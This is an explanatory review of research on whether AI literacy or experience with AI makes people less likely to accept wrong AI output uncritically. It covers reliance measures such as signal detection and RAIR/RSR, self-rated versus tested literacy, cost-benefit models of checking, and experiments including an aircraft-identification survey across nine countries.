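# Does AI Literacy or Experience with AI Reduce Uncritical Acceptance of AI Output?

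## What AI literacy, familiarity and uncritical acceptance mean, and how each is measured

In 2023 a group of lawyers unknowingly submitted a court brief that cited six nonexistent cases. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to predict text, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, had made them up. The citations looked real, but checking any legal database would have exposed them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use this example to show that skilled professionals also accept plausible wrong output. They say this is more likely when people have too little time to check the output or too little education about where these systems go wrong.

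Many institutions hope that education will reduce uncritical acceptance of AI output. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required companies that provide or operate AI systems to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI skills. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025) gives this rule as one reason for measuring such skills. People who know how AI systems work, or who use them every day, would plausibly catch more of their mistakes, but knowledge might instead make people warier of all AI output, good and bad alike, and long use might make them check less. Whether a study can tell these possibilities apart depends on how it measures what people know about AI, how much they have used it, and what they do with its answers.

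### Accepting an error and failing to check

*Overreliance* means accepting wrong AI output, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct output. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, Microsoft) defines *appropriate reliance* as accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. *Automation bias*, a term from older research on automated systems, is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It is one of several explanations of overreliance. People may also accept a wrong answer because they are short of time.

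All of these terms except automation bias describe outcomes, while *uncritical acceptance* describes the process of accepting output without evaluating it, whether or not the output is right. A lawyer who pastes in six citations without checking them has accepted them uncritically, even if they all happen to be real. Someone can also over-rely on AI without accepting its output uncritically, for example by looking up a source, misreading it and then accepting a false claim.

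The two therefore require different evidence. To observe overreliance, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, so they often plant a *seeded error*, a deliberately wrong answer, to see who accepts it. To observe the process, they need a record of *verification*, meaning any act of checking, such as opening a source, redoing a calculation or running a test. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking clicks on sources and follow-up questions alongside the usual measures, because a person who relies heavily on AI and verifies little may be overrelying even when the outcomes look fine.

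However, it can be sensible not to check an AI's answer. Passi and colleagues take up an example from Fok and Weld in which a person has been right 60% of the time on some task and the AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI on an occasion when it is wrong, a grader who looks only at the outcome has to call the reliance inappropriate, even though the strategy was sensible. But users seldom know such figures. According to Passi and colleagues, they often treat the fluency, length and speed of an answer as signs that it is accurate, and long answers also take more effort to check.

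Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice because it seems the best on offer. So a survey in which people with more AI knowledge report less trust does not establish that they follow AI less, let alone that they accept fewer errors. The important property of trust is its *calibration*, or how closely a person's trust in the AI matches how often it is right, so low trust in a system that is nearly always right is also badly calibrated.

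### Acceptance rates, discrimination and response bias

The simplest measures track how much people go along with the AI. Researchers may record how often a person's final answer matches the AI's (agreement), or how often a person who first disagreed switches to the AI's answer (the switch fraction). For numerical estimates they use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's estimate as a fraction of the gap between that estimate and their own first guess. For example, someone who guesses 100, sees an AI estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. If any of these measures falls after a course on AI, it might equally mean that people had learned to spot errors or that they had begun to ignore the AI's advice even when it was right.

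To find out which, one needs the acceptance rates for right and wrong output side by side. Let H be the share of right output that a person accepts, and F the share of wrong output that the same person accepts. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, put these rates into signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. It gives two numbers:

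d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas assume that each answer gives the user some impression of soundness, and that the user accepts any answer whose impression exceeds a threshold. They also assume that right answers give a stronger impression on average, and that impressions vary equally widely around the averages for right and wrong answers. The distance between the two averages is d′. It measures *discrimination*, the ability to accept right output more often than wrong output, and is zero when H and F are equal. The threshold's position gives c, the *response bias*, which is a general tendency to accept (c below zero) or reject (c above zero) output regardless of its quality.

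An invented example shows why both numbers are necessary. Ana, Ben and Chloe see the same 20 AI answers, 16 right and 4 wrong. Ana accepts all 20. Ben rejects 4 of the right answers and 1 of the wrong ones. Chloe rejects 1 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones.

| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | H | F | d′ | c | Answers handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
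| Ana | 16 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | no discrimination (H = F) | far below 0 | 16 of 20 |
| Ben | 12 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.67 | 13 of 20 |
| Chloe | 15 of 16 | 1 of 4 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 2.21 | −0.43 | 18 of 20 |

Ben accepts three errors and Ana accepts four, but Ben is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. He rejects both at the same rate, and could have got the same result by rejecting a quarter of the answers at random. He ends up worse off than Ana because most of the answers he rejects are right. A researcher who recorded only accepted errors would still credit him with better judgement than Ana. Only Chloe can tell the answers apart. She accepts 16 answers and Ben accepts 15, so a researcher who counted only total acceptances would rank her as less critical than Ben.

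Ana's case also shows a technical problem. When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite and the formulas fail, which happens often when each person sees only a few errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a standard correction, which is to add one half to each count and one to each total. Ana's rates become 16.5/17 and 4.5/5, or 0.97 and 0.90, and her d′ comes out at about 0.6. She did not distinguish correct output from errors at all, so this value is an artefact of the correction, which shifts a rate out of 4 further than a rate out of 16. Chloe's score is also fragile because there were so few errors. If she had let one more through, her d′ would have dropped from 2.21 to 1.53. A d′ based on four seeded errors is weak evidence about one person, and researchers do better to estimate it over many items or many people.

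Some studies, including *Measuring the Human Contribution*, treat the error as the signal, so a "hit" means a mistake caught. This convention changes the sign of c but not the value of d′, so readers comparing studies have to check which convention each one uses.

Neither a negative nor a positive c is good in itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats over-reliance as a threshold set too low for what is at stake, and blanket suspicion as one set too high. The best setting depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless correction, and on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues analysed, people trying to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. These people could have done much better by accepting more advice,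 with no gain in judgement, so better results after training do not prove better discrimination.

Berger and colleagues examined ten such datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos, and looked at the cases where a person's own view differed from the AI's. When the AI was right, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. With H at 0.34 and F at 0.20, d′ is only about 0.4 and c about 0.6, which means that people mostly stuck to their first answer and discriminated a little between right and wrong advice. The 80% alone would therefore overstate their vigilance. These figures are rough because they come from pooled averages, and only one of the ten datasets involved an LLM, the now old ChatGPT 3.5. Still, they are a reason not to assume that people generally accept too much AI advice.

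### The Appropriateness of Reliance measure

Schemmer and colleagues start from a gap in the plain acceptance rates. Suppose a person gives the same answer as the AI. Perhaps the AI persuaded them, or perhaps they would have said the same without it. To find out, the researchers have each participant answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. They drop the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because those reveal nothing about reliance, and compute two ratios from the rest:

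Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the person switched to the AI's answer, as a share of all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which a person kept their initial answer, out of those where that answer was right and the AI was wrong.

RAIR and RSR together are called the *Appropriateness of Reliance*. A perfect user would score 1 on both. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never follows it has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. In a task with two possible answers, RAIR equals H and RSR equals 1 − F if H and F are computed only over disagreements.

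We can reread Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment this way. About 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Among participants who saw only the AI's advice, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR to mean that people were good at recognising wrong advice. Yet the same people adopted right advice in 30% of cases and wrong advice in 28%, which gives a d′ of about 0.04. They hardly distinguished right advice from wrong, and their RSR was high because they usually kept their own answer. A second group also saw which words had driven the AI's verdict. Their RAIR was higher, at 38.87%, while their RSR was similar, at 69.45%, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. This gain is small and at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

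Later writers use the labels loosely. Passi and colleagues describe correct AI reliance as agreement with correct output, even when the user had the right answer from the start. Schemmer and colleagues leave those cases out. Under the looser definition, a person who knows the subject well will score higher without relying on the AI.

All these measures suit tasks in which the AI gives one answer that is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues explain why they work poorly for LLMs. A conversation has no single moment of acceptance, and an early suggestion may shape everything the user writes afterwards. An answer can be broadly right but contain one wrong figure, so a user may accept some parts and reject others. Advice about a career or a relationship has no known correct answer to compare it with. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measures such as how much AI text remains in the final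 draft and whether the user achieved their goal. Most controlled experiments avoid these problems by using quiz questions, factual claims or diagnoses, which are easier to score but differ from ordinary use.

The gap is wider when AI systems act as agents that run commands or change files. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) reviewed the instruments for measuring competent use of generative AI, with a search up to August 2026, and found no validated test of whether a person can do the full job of supervising such an agent. That job includes limiting the agent's permissions and asking for evidence when it reports that a task is complete.

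### AI literacy and its components

Researchers often cite the definition of AI literacy by Duri Long and Brian Magerko, who in 2020 described it as a set of competencies. According to *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024), which quotes the definition, a person who has them can judge AI systems critically, work well with them, and put them to use in private life and at work. The framework lists 17 competencies and 15 considerations for people who design lessons. It covers the core concepts and processes of AI, how people and AI interact, and the effects of AI on society. Many later instruments follow a shorter scheme by Ng and colleagues with four dimensions: know and understand, use and apply, evaluate and create, and ethics.

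The definition of AI literacy includes evaluating AI output critically, which makes it true by definition that AI literacy reduces uncritical acceptance. Researchers can test the claim only if they measure literacy and the acceptance of errors by different means.

The older frameworks also predate the tools most people now have in mind. Zhang and Magerko (2025) point out in *Generative AI Literacy* that these frameworks don't cover invented facts or the limited amount of text an LLM can process at once. From a review of 100 publications, Zhang and Magerko drew up 12 guidelines in four groups: choosing and prompting a tool, understanding the interaction, understanding the output, and understanding the technology in general. One guideline, on whether to use AI at all, includes a rule from a UNESCO flow chart that users can follow without knowing how an LLM works: it is unsafe to use ChatGPT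 if correctness is critical and the user cannot verify the output.

### Self-ratings, knowledge tests and signs of familiarity

Researchers measure AI literacy mainly by asking people how much they know or by giving them questions with right answers. Verí, citing a review by Lintner, reports that there were 16 AI literacy scales by mid-2024, 13 of them self-ratings.

Three self-rating scales recur in this research. SNAIL, the Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy, has 31 items on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. AILS, the AI Literacy Scale, has 12 items on awareness, use, evaluation and ethics. MAILS, the Meta AI Literacy Scale, adds psychological traits such as self-efficacy, the belief that one can cope. It has a 10-item short form on which people rate themselves from 0 to 10. The statements in these scales resemble one that teachers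 rated in *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026): "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." People who agree with this statement are confident that they can tell the difference, but they may not have the knowledge to do so.

Knowledge tests resemble school exams. The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) has 20 multiple-choice questions, and Jin and colleagues validated it with 355 students in higher education. Some questions test whether students know what a token is or which sentence best describes an LLM. Others are closer to testing whether students accept errors. In one, an AI tool has summarised a research paper on screen time and attention in children, and the student chooses the next step: accept the summary, ask the AI for more detail, check it against the original paper, or get another summary from a second AI tool. Markus and colleagues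 built a broader test for adults, the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS). Its 51 questions cover applying, creating, detecting and understanding AI, as well as ethics and generative AI.

Tests also have faults. A student can choose the answer that says to check the original paper, yet never do so in practice. Much of what the tests cover also has little to do with catching errors. For example, one question in the study by Zhang and colleagues is about which classroom task suits a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. Knowing this is useful, but it doesn't help a student spot an invented citation. Questions can also become outdated. The answer to a GLAT item on whether an LLM can summarise the latest market trends depends on the date at which a model's training data end, which matters less now that chatbots search the web.

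*AI familiarity* means exposure to AI through use, work or hearing about it, whether or not the person understands it. Researchers usually measure it by proxy. Markus and colleagues asked participants how often they used AI at work and in private, on a five-point scale from "almost never" to "daily". Other studies ask about years of use, earlier courses or programming experience. Each of these measures is incomplete. Someone who has an LLM polish emails every day may never have encountered a serious error, and a programmer with twenty years' experience may have started using an LLM last month. Programming experience is related to tested knowledge, though. On AICOS, the 105 participants with a background in computer science outscored the other 409 by a little under half a standard deviation. The two groups' scores still overlap heavily, so a researcher who uses programming experience as a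 proxy for AI literacy will misclassify many people.

### How far self-ratings agree with test scores

The choice of instrument matters because people's ratings of their own AI literacy barely track their test scores. Markus and colleagues gave 514 German-speaking adults both AICOS, a test, and the short form of MAILS, a self-rating questionnaire. The correlation between the two was r = .04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. AICOS scores correlated at .58 with questions from two other knowledge tests, so the test was measuring something consistent. Random measurement error doesn't explain the weak correlation either, since a standard correction for the instruments' reliability raises it only to about .05.

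Verí collected the comparable results. A study by Koch and colleagues with 120 adults found r = .21, and one with a 12-question version of AICOS and 2,131 adults found .05. His pooled estimate for the three studies is .055, with a 95% interval from −.047 to .156. He warns that all three studies come from one research programme and rely on MAILS for the self-rating, and that the largest reports a p-value inconsistent with its correlation and sample size. So the pooled estimate does not establish the true correlation for people in general or for other scales.

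The results from outside that programme are only slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues based self-ratings and test questions on the same framework, which should have favoured agreement, and gave both to 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. The twelve correlations between the parts of the self-rating and the parts of the test ran from .07 to .24. Even the most strongly correlated parts share only about 6% of their variation. When the researchers sorted the teachers into profiles, 43 rated themselves high and scored low, while 59 rated themselves low and scored near the average. When they analysed teachers with and without AI literacy training separately, a profile of mild overestimation appeared only among those who had some training. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they describe the experienced group as the better calibrated.

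Jin and colleagues had 83 students work on tasks with the help of a chatbot. GLAT scores predicted the students' performance better than their self-rated ChatGPT skill did. In Verí's account of the same analysis, the coefficient for the self-rating was slightly negative and not statistically significant. The sample was small, and the study measured task performance, which is not the same as catching errors. Still, if a study finds that "AI literacy" goes with more trust or more acceptance, the meaning of that finding depends on whether the researchers used a test or a self-rating, because a self-rating may capture little more than confidence.

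### Knowledge of the subject at hand

A specialist in the relevant case law might have noticed the six invented citations without knowing anything about LLMs, and a person with no legal training might have looked them up because they knew that LLMs invent references. A study that records only whether people rejected the wrong output cannot show whether they did so because of their legal knowledge or their knowledge of LLMs.

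Jin and colleagues warn that researchers may mistake a lack of subject knowledge for a lack of AI literacy. In their chatbot tasks, they controlled for students' initial performance and existing ability to read data visualisations. Researchers may also make the opposite mistake of attributing good performance to AI literacy when it came from subject knowledge. People with more education scored higher on AICOS, and they probably also know more of the answers to general quiz questions. In a quiz with seeded errors, they would show a high d′ simply by comparing the AI's answers with what they already knew.

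Asking participants for an initial answer removes part of this problem, because it shows what they believed before seeing the AI's output. Berger and colleagues had such answers in five of their datasets and divided the participants into high, middle and low performers by their accuracy without AI. High performers made better decisions overall. But when participants and the AI disagreed, the researchers found no systematic difference between high and low performers in discrimination, the ability to judge whether the AI or they themselves were right, or in response bias.

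## Why knowledge and experience could push reliance either way

A lawyer who knows that LLMs invent references may look up every citation in an AI-written brief, or may feel able to spot fakes at a glance and look up none. Experience could also increase or reduce checking. After a year of using an LLM, one person has run into several embarrassing mistakes and knows where to expect more, while another has seen only answers that looked fine and has stopped checking.

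A simple formula for when checking is worth the effort helps to separate these possibilities, since they affect different terms in it.

### When checking is worth the effort

Suppose someone has an answer from an AI and can either accept it or check it first. Checking pays on average when

(1 − p) × d × L > k

where p is the person's estimate of the chance that the answer is right, d is the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, L is the loss from accepting an error, and k is the cost of the check. The left-hand side is the loss that a check prevents on average. The formula is only an illustration. It ignores the cost of fixing an error, and it treats a check as something people either do or don't do.

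| Situation | p | d | L | k | Loss prevented by a check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 0.80 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | yes |
| Better system, same work | 0.98 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | no |
| Better system, higher stakes | 0.98 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | yes |
| Better system, quicker check | 0.98 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | yes |

With the values in the first two rows, the break-even point is p = 0.90. A user who checked everything from the older system and checks almost nothing from its successor may therefore be behaving sensibly. The same user should start checking again if they give the better system work where an error does ten times as much harm, or if they find a much quicker way to check. The user's estimate of p also has to be accurate. If the AI is still right only 80% of the time and the user believes the figure is 98%, they skip checks whose expected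 benefit is twice the effort they take.

According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that participants engaged more with AI output when checking it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more apparent.

It can be rational to follow an AI that is less accurate than oneself, because solving a problem takes effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a case where a right answer earns a reward and a wrong one incurs a penalty. The person does best to follow the AI unless their accuracy exceeds the AI's by more than the value of the effort saved divided by the sum of the reward and penalty. If the reward and penalty are 5 each and the effort saved is worth 1, they should defer even when they are up to 10 percentage points more accurate. Teaching this person about AI would not change their choice, because they already know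 which is more accurate.

The loss from an unchecked error may also fall on someone other than the person using the AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, and an employer who loses more than the worker if the task goes wrong. In this model, the worker can skip checks that the employer would want, even without any bias or false belief about the AI. Two workers who differ only slightly in how well they detect errors may also delegate and check quite differently.

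*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to check an AI's drafts and for how long. In its main example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, a worker who checks optimally misses errors in 0.85% of drafts however good the AI is, because they spend less time checking a better one. So an improved AI may save such a worker time without reducing the number of errors they accept.

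In this model, misjudging how often the AI errs wastes time. If the AI errs often enough, a worker who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. A worker who thinks it errs ten times more often than it does loses only about 7 minutes. That comparison favours suspicion, but Lijo's suspicious worker only spends longer checking and never throws away a correct draft. Users who reject good answers outright could lose far more time.

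### How knowledge could change checking

AI literacy can lower an inflated p, but it may be more useful for showing that p varies by type of output. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends that students verify every reference an AI generates, but only a 25% sample of the data that a tool such as Elicit extracts directly from a paper it has ingested, since this process produces far fewer factual errors. A student who follows both rules may catch nearly as many mistakes as one who checks everything, with less work. Knowledge can also raise d. Someone who knows that invented citations usually look real will search a legal database instead of judging whether the case name sounds right. Both effects would improve discrimination.

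A person who has learned only that AI makes mistakes has no reason to suspect one answer more than another, so they lower p for all of them. If they respond by checking more, they'll catch more errors but spend more time. If they simply reject more answers, they change their response bias and lose good output along with the bad. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau found that calls for scepticism tended to make people's performance worse.

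Knowledge could also make people confident that they would notice errors without deliberately checking for them. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a user believes they catch nine errors in ten just by reading the answer. They would then expect to miss an error in only 2% of answers, so a deliberate check would seem as pointless as it would with an AI that is right 98% of the time. If they actually catch only one error in ten, they miss an error in 18% of answers, and the check is well worth doing.

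Programmers seem prone to a similar problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work on Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect with no visible sign of failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, and some had run generic checks that could not have exposed the problem.

Even real skill at checking AI output may have a drawback. In Huang and colleagues' model, it can make delegating a task to the AI worthwhile for some workers even when their employer would be better off if the workers did it themselves.

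### How experience could change checking

Research on automation has long treated trust as partly learned, with people adjusting it as they see how a system performs. A run of good answers raises a user's trust and, if the run is representative, makes that trust better calibrated. But it also leaves the user less prepared for the next error. Citing earlier reviews, Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report that more accurate automation can increase automation bias because users stop evaluating a system they consider highly reliable. They also report that experience may reduce overreliance but does not eliminate it.

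In this literature, *complacency* means failing to monitor an automated system closely enough, which can happen without any mistaken belief about the system's accuracy. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, conclude that it arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects both novices and experts, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. If they are right, someone could know exactly how often an AI errs and still miss an error because their mind is on something else. But their review predates LLMs, and reading a single chatbot answer is unlike monitoring a machine while doing several other jobs.

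Experience also gives users biased feedback. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who learn whether an answer is true only when they verify it, and who form a weaker, over-optimistic impression of answers they don't verify. A lawyer whose false citation nobody notices, for example, will count it as a success. Users who stop checking therefore lose the information that might persuade them to start again. Biswas assumes this asymmetry, so the simulation isn't evidence for it, but it is hard to see how people could learn from errors they never discover. Colleagues can also increase overreliance. When the simulated users could see others accepting unchecked answers, and this made them more willing to do the same, the measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51.

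Dissanayake and colleagues heard such accounts in interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another had become more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. A third found that their coding skills were getting rusty because they generated everything with AI. That would lower d in the formula, meaning they would be less likely to catch an error even when they looked. These are a few people's recollections, but they suggest that it matters a good deal whether an AI's failures are visible.

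Lijo uses a standard statistical rule to calculate how many good answers would justify a user in giving up checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below his threshold of 0.85%, the user needs 352 drafts in a row without an error. For the 10% error rate at which the simpler formula breaks even, the same rule gives 29 answers. In both cases, the user must have checked every answer, on the same kind of task, so a year of answers that merely caused no trouble doesn't count.

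### The beginner's bubble and the inverted U

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, combine the rival predictions into a single curve. They group knowledge, familiarity and experience as a person's "background" in AI. They predict that people with no background will be wary of AI and reject even good advice from it, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. People with a little background will rely on it too much, because they know enough to think they understand AI but not enough to recognise its limits. People with a substantial background will rely on it about as much as its performance warrants. Reliance therefore rises with background to a peak, then falls part of the way back. Horowitz and Kahn report support for this pattern from a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

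The peak is based on the "beginner's bubble", which Sanchez and Dunning (2018) described in *Overconfidence among beginners*. In four of their six studies, participants learned a task from repeated trials, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. They were not overconfident at the start, but after a few trials they formed elaborate, mistaken theories about how to do the task, and their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Their confidence then levelled off while their performance slowly improved.

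This finding is far from establishing Horowitz and Kahn's curve, because Sanchez and Dunning measured people's confidence in their own judgement, while the curve depends on their confidence in AI. These two kinds of confidence could have opposite effects on reliance. Horowitz and Kahn predict that people who are more confident in their own ability at a task will be less influenced by a decision aid. So a beginner who overestimates their understanding of AI might accept too much of its advice, while a beginner who overestimates their medical knowledge might ignore an AI's correct diagnosis. Participants' confidence in Sanchez and Dunning's studies also began to rise again after the pause, so the finding gives no reason to expect a lasting decline among experts.

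Even if the inverted U is real, it describes how much people rely on AI, not how well they choose when to rely on it. Experts who accepted a moderate share of answers at random would fit the right-hand end of the curve but have a d′ of zero. The curve also combines knowledge and experience into "background", so it has no separate place for someone who uses an LLM every day without understanding it.

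### Blaming the AI for a gap in the prompt

A user who notices an error still has to decide what it implies about the next answer. In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues argue that people often get this wrong because of *correspondence bias*, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character or ability while overlooking their circumstances. In their example, a user of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot wants to remove incomplete rows from a table of job listings, but Copilot cannot see the data file. It guesses the column names, including "Location", "Industry" and "Sector", which are not in the file. The user may conclude that Copilot is bad at programming, when the prompt lacked the information Copilot needed.

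Leffrang and colleagues draw on psychology for three possible causes of the bias. Users may not realise that Copilot lacks the file. They may expect near-perfect performance and so judge it harshly after a single failure. Or they may form a quick judgement and then lack the motivation or ability to correct it. AI literacy could help with all three, so they predict that AI-literate people will take less of the bad advice when they see it and more of the good advice on the next task, whereas general wariness would not help people tell good advice from bad. They designed a programming experiment to test both predictions.

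They also have an explanation for earlier results that seem to point the other way. In an experiment by Pinski and colleagues, people who read instructions about AI delegated more to it, by 14.1 percentage points. But the AI in that experiment improved performance on average, so delegating more mostly helped. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the same people would have handled bad advice.

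Still, the user who blames Copilot may have a point. An assistant that invents column names instead of asking for them has a weakness that will show up again whenever a prompt leaves something out. A good explanation of a system's errors can also restore more trust than the system deserves. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, students distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. But the explanation also increased their reliance on aids that did not merit it. Knowing why an AI fails could therefore reduce under-reliance in some people and lead others to rely on it too much.

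### When knowledge of limitations goes out of date

The Copilot example is now dated. When Leffrang and colleagues designed their experiment, users had to supply the column names to get them right. In October 2026, Dissanayake and colleagues described coding agents that plan changes, modify files, run code and tests, and revise until they reach a solution. An agent with access to the project can open the data file and read the column names itself. Someone who learned the older lesson and still checks every column name by hand is guarding against a mistake that such an agent is unlikely to make.

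Experienced users may also be using the wrong check. Running the code was a good way to catch an invented column name, which usually makes a program crash. But the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were in code that passed the available checks. Running the code almost never catches errors like these (its d is close to zero), and a user who relies on it may accept them with more confidence than someone who never learned a checking method.

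Recent reviews sometimes repeat old claims about AI's limitations too. Romeo and Conti wrote in 2025 that AI "still struggles with complex decision-making" and with tasks that require common sense, citing a 2021 article. That article predates ChatGPT and is a poor guide to systems that now carry out whole programming tasks on their own.

Understanding a general principle about how LLMs fail stays useful for longer than memorising a list of weaknesses, which has to be updated as the tools change. For example, an LLM that lacks a piece of information may fill the gap with a plausible guess, and this still applies to a 2026 agent whose user has not given it access to a file it needs. People who understand that principle can work out for themselves which outputs to check when they use newer tools.

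## Experiments that give wrong AI advice to people with more and less AI knowledge

Most experiments on this question randomise who sees wrong advice but only measure how much each person knows about AI, because researchers cannot assign prior knowledge at random. Randomising the advice gives good evidence of how much damage wrong advice does. The evidence of why some people resist it is weaker, because people who know more about AI may also be better educated, younger or more skilled at the task, and any of these could be what protects them. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

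Suppose programmers with high AI literacy accept 20% of an assistant's wrong code, and programmers with low AI literacy accept 40%. An employer could use that result to choose who reviews AI-written code, whatever the reason for the difference. But the employer couldn't use it to decide whether to pay for an AI course, because those with high AI literacy may just be better at programming.

Participants also see far more errors than most people do in ordinary use, often in 30% to 50% of the advice. At such rates, someone who distrusts everything loses little good advice and avoids many errors. General wariness can therefore look like good judgement unless the researchers also report how participants responded to correct advice.

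### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

In 2022, before LLMs were widely used, Horowitz and Kahn tested their inverted-U prediction by surveying about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. The figures below come from the 2023 preprint of the study, which was published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They learned which features to look for, such as the shape of the tail, and practised five times with feedback. In each of ten rounds, they then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After most first answers, they received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.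 Both the choice of adviser and whether its recommendation was right were random. Participants could then keep their answer or switch.

After the ten rounds, participants answered questions about their background in AI, which formed an index. Two fifths of the index came from familiarity, meaning whether they had heard or read about AI from friends, the news or other sources. Another two fifths came from experience, which covered programming and using applications they recognised as AI. Knowledge, measured by two quiz questions, made up the last fifth, half as much as familiarity.

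The table shows how often Horowitz and Kahn's models predict that people switch after a recommendation from the AI, with other characteristics held at their averages.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

All four measures have the predicted hump, but there is little evidence about people with high scores. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions fully, so hardly anyone could have scored high on all three components. The 16% for the background index is an extrapolation from the preprint's coefficients to an index score of 1, the top of the scale, when nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 the same coefficients give about 19%, nearly the same as the 20% for people with no background. The fitted curve peaks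 at about 0.42, and three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so most of the sample was on the rising part, where more background went with more switching.

The formula behind the curve contains only the score and its square, so the curve can bend only once. If switching rose and then levelled off, the fitted curve might still turn down at the end. But the raw averages also fall after a peak, so the formula doesn't fully account for the downturn. The models also use only 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice, because they require answers about political views and attitudes to AI that many participants did not give. The attitude questions had a "don't know" option, which people with little background may have chosen more often.

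### Whether the curve shows better judgement

The switching rate pools right and wrong advice, so even a perfectly measured curve would not show who had better judgement. The AI was right only about half the time in a task with two possible answers, so its advice was no better than guessing, and someone who knew this would have ignored it. There is therefore no reason to call the experts' switching appropriate, although Horowitz and Kahn interpret the fall at the top of the curve as reliance that matches the AI's actual performance. If ignoring the advice was the right response, the people with the least background did better than those in the middle, because they switched less. It would be unfair to call participants' switching careless, since they could not have known how poor the advice was, and in about half of the AI rounds they had read that the algorithm was extensively tested.

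An appendix figure in the preprint comes closer to measuring discrimination, because it compares switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one. Among participants who had done poorly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that were corrections rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. These participants were probably close to guessing, so they would have disagreed with right and wrong advice about equally often. If so, 50% means no discrimination, and 70% means they adopted right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. This is the best sign in the study that people with more background chose better, but it concerns one subgroup and leaves out cases where people kept their first answer.

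AI background also barely predicts what a person will do in a given round. The models that include it have a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit where 0 means the model explains nothing) of about 0.01 or less. A weak relationship can still be real, and a difference of a few percentage points could matter across thousands of decisions, but AI background would be a poor basis for deciding which individuals to trust with an AI system.

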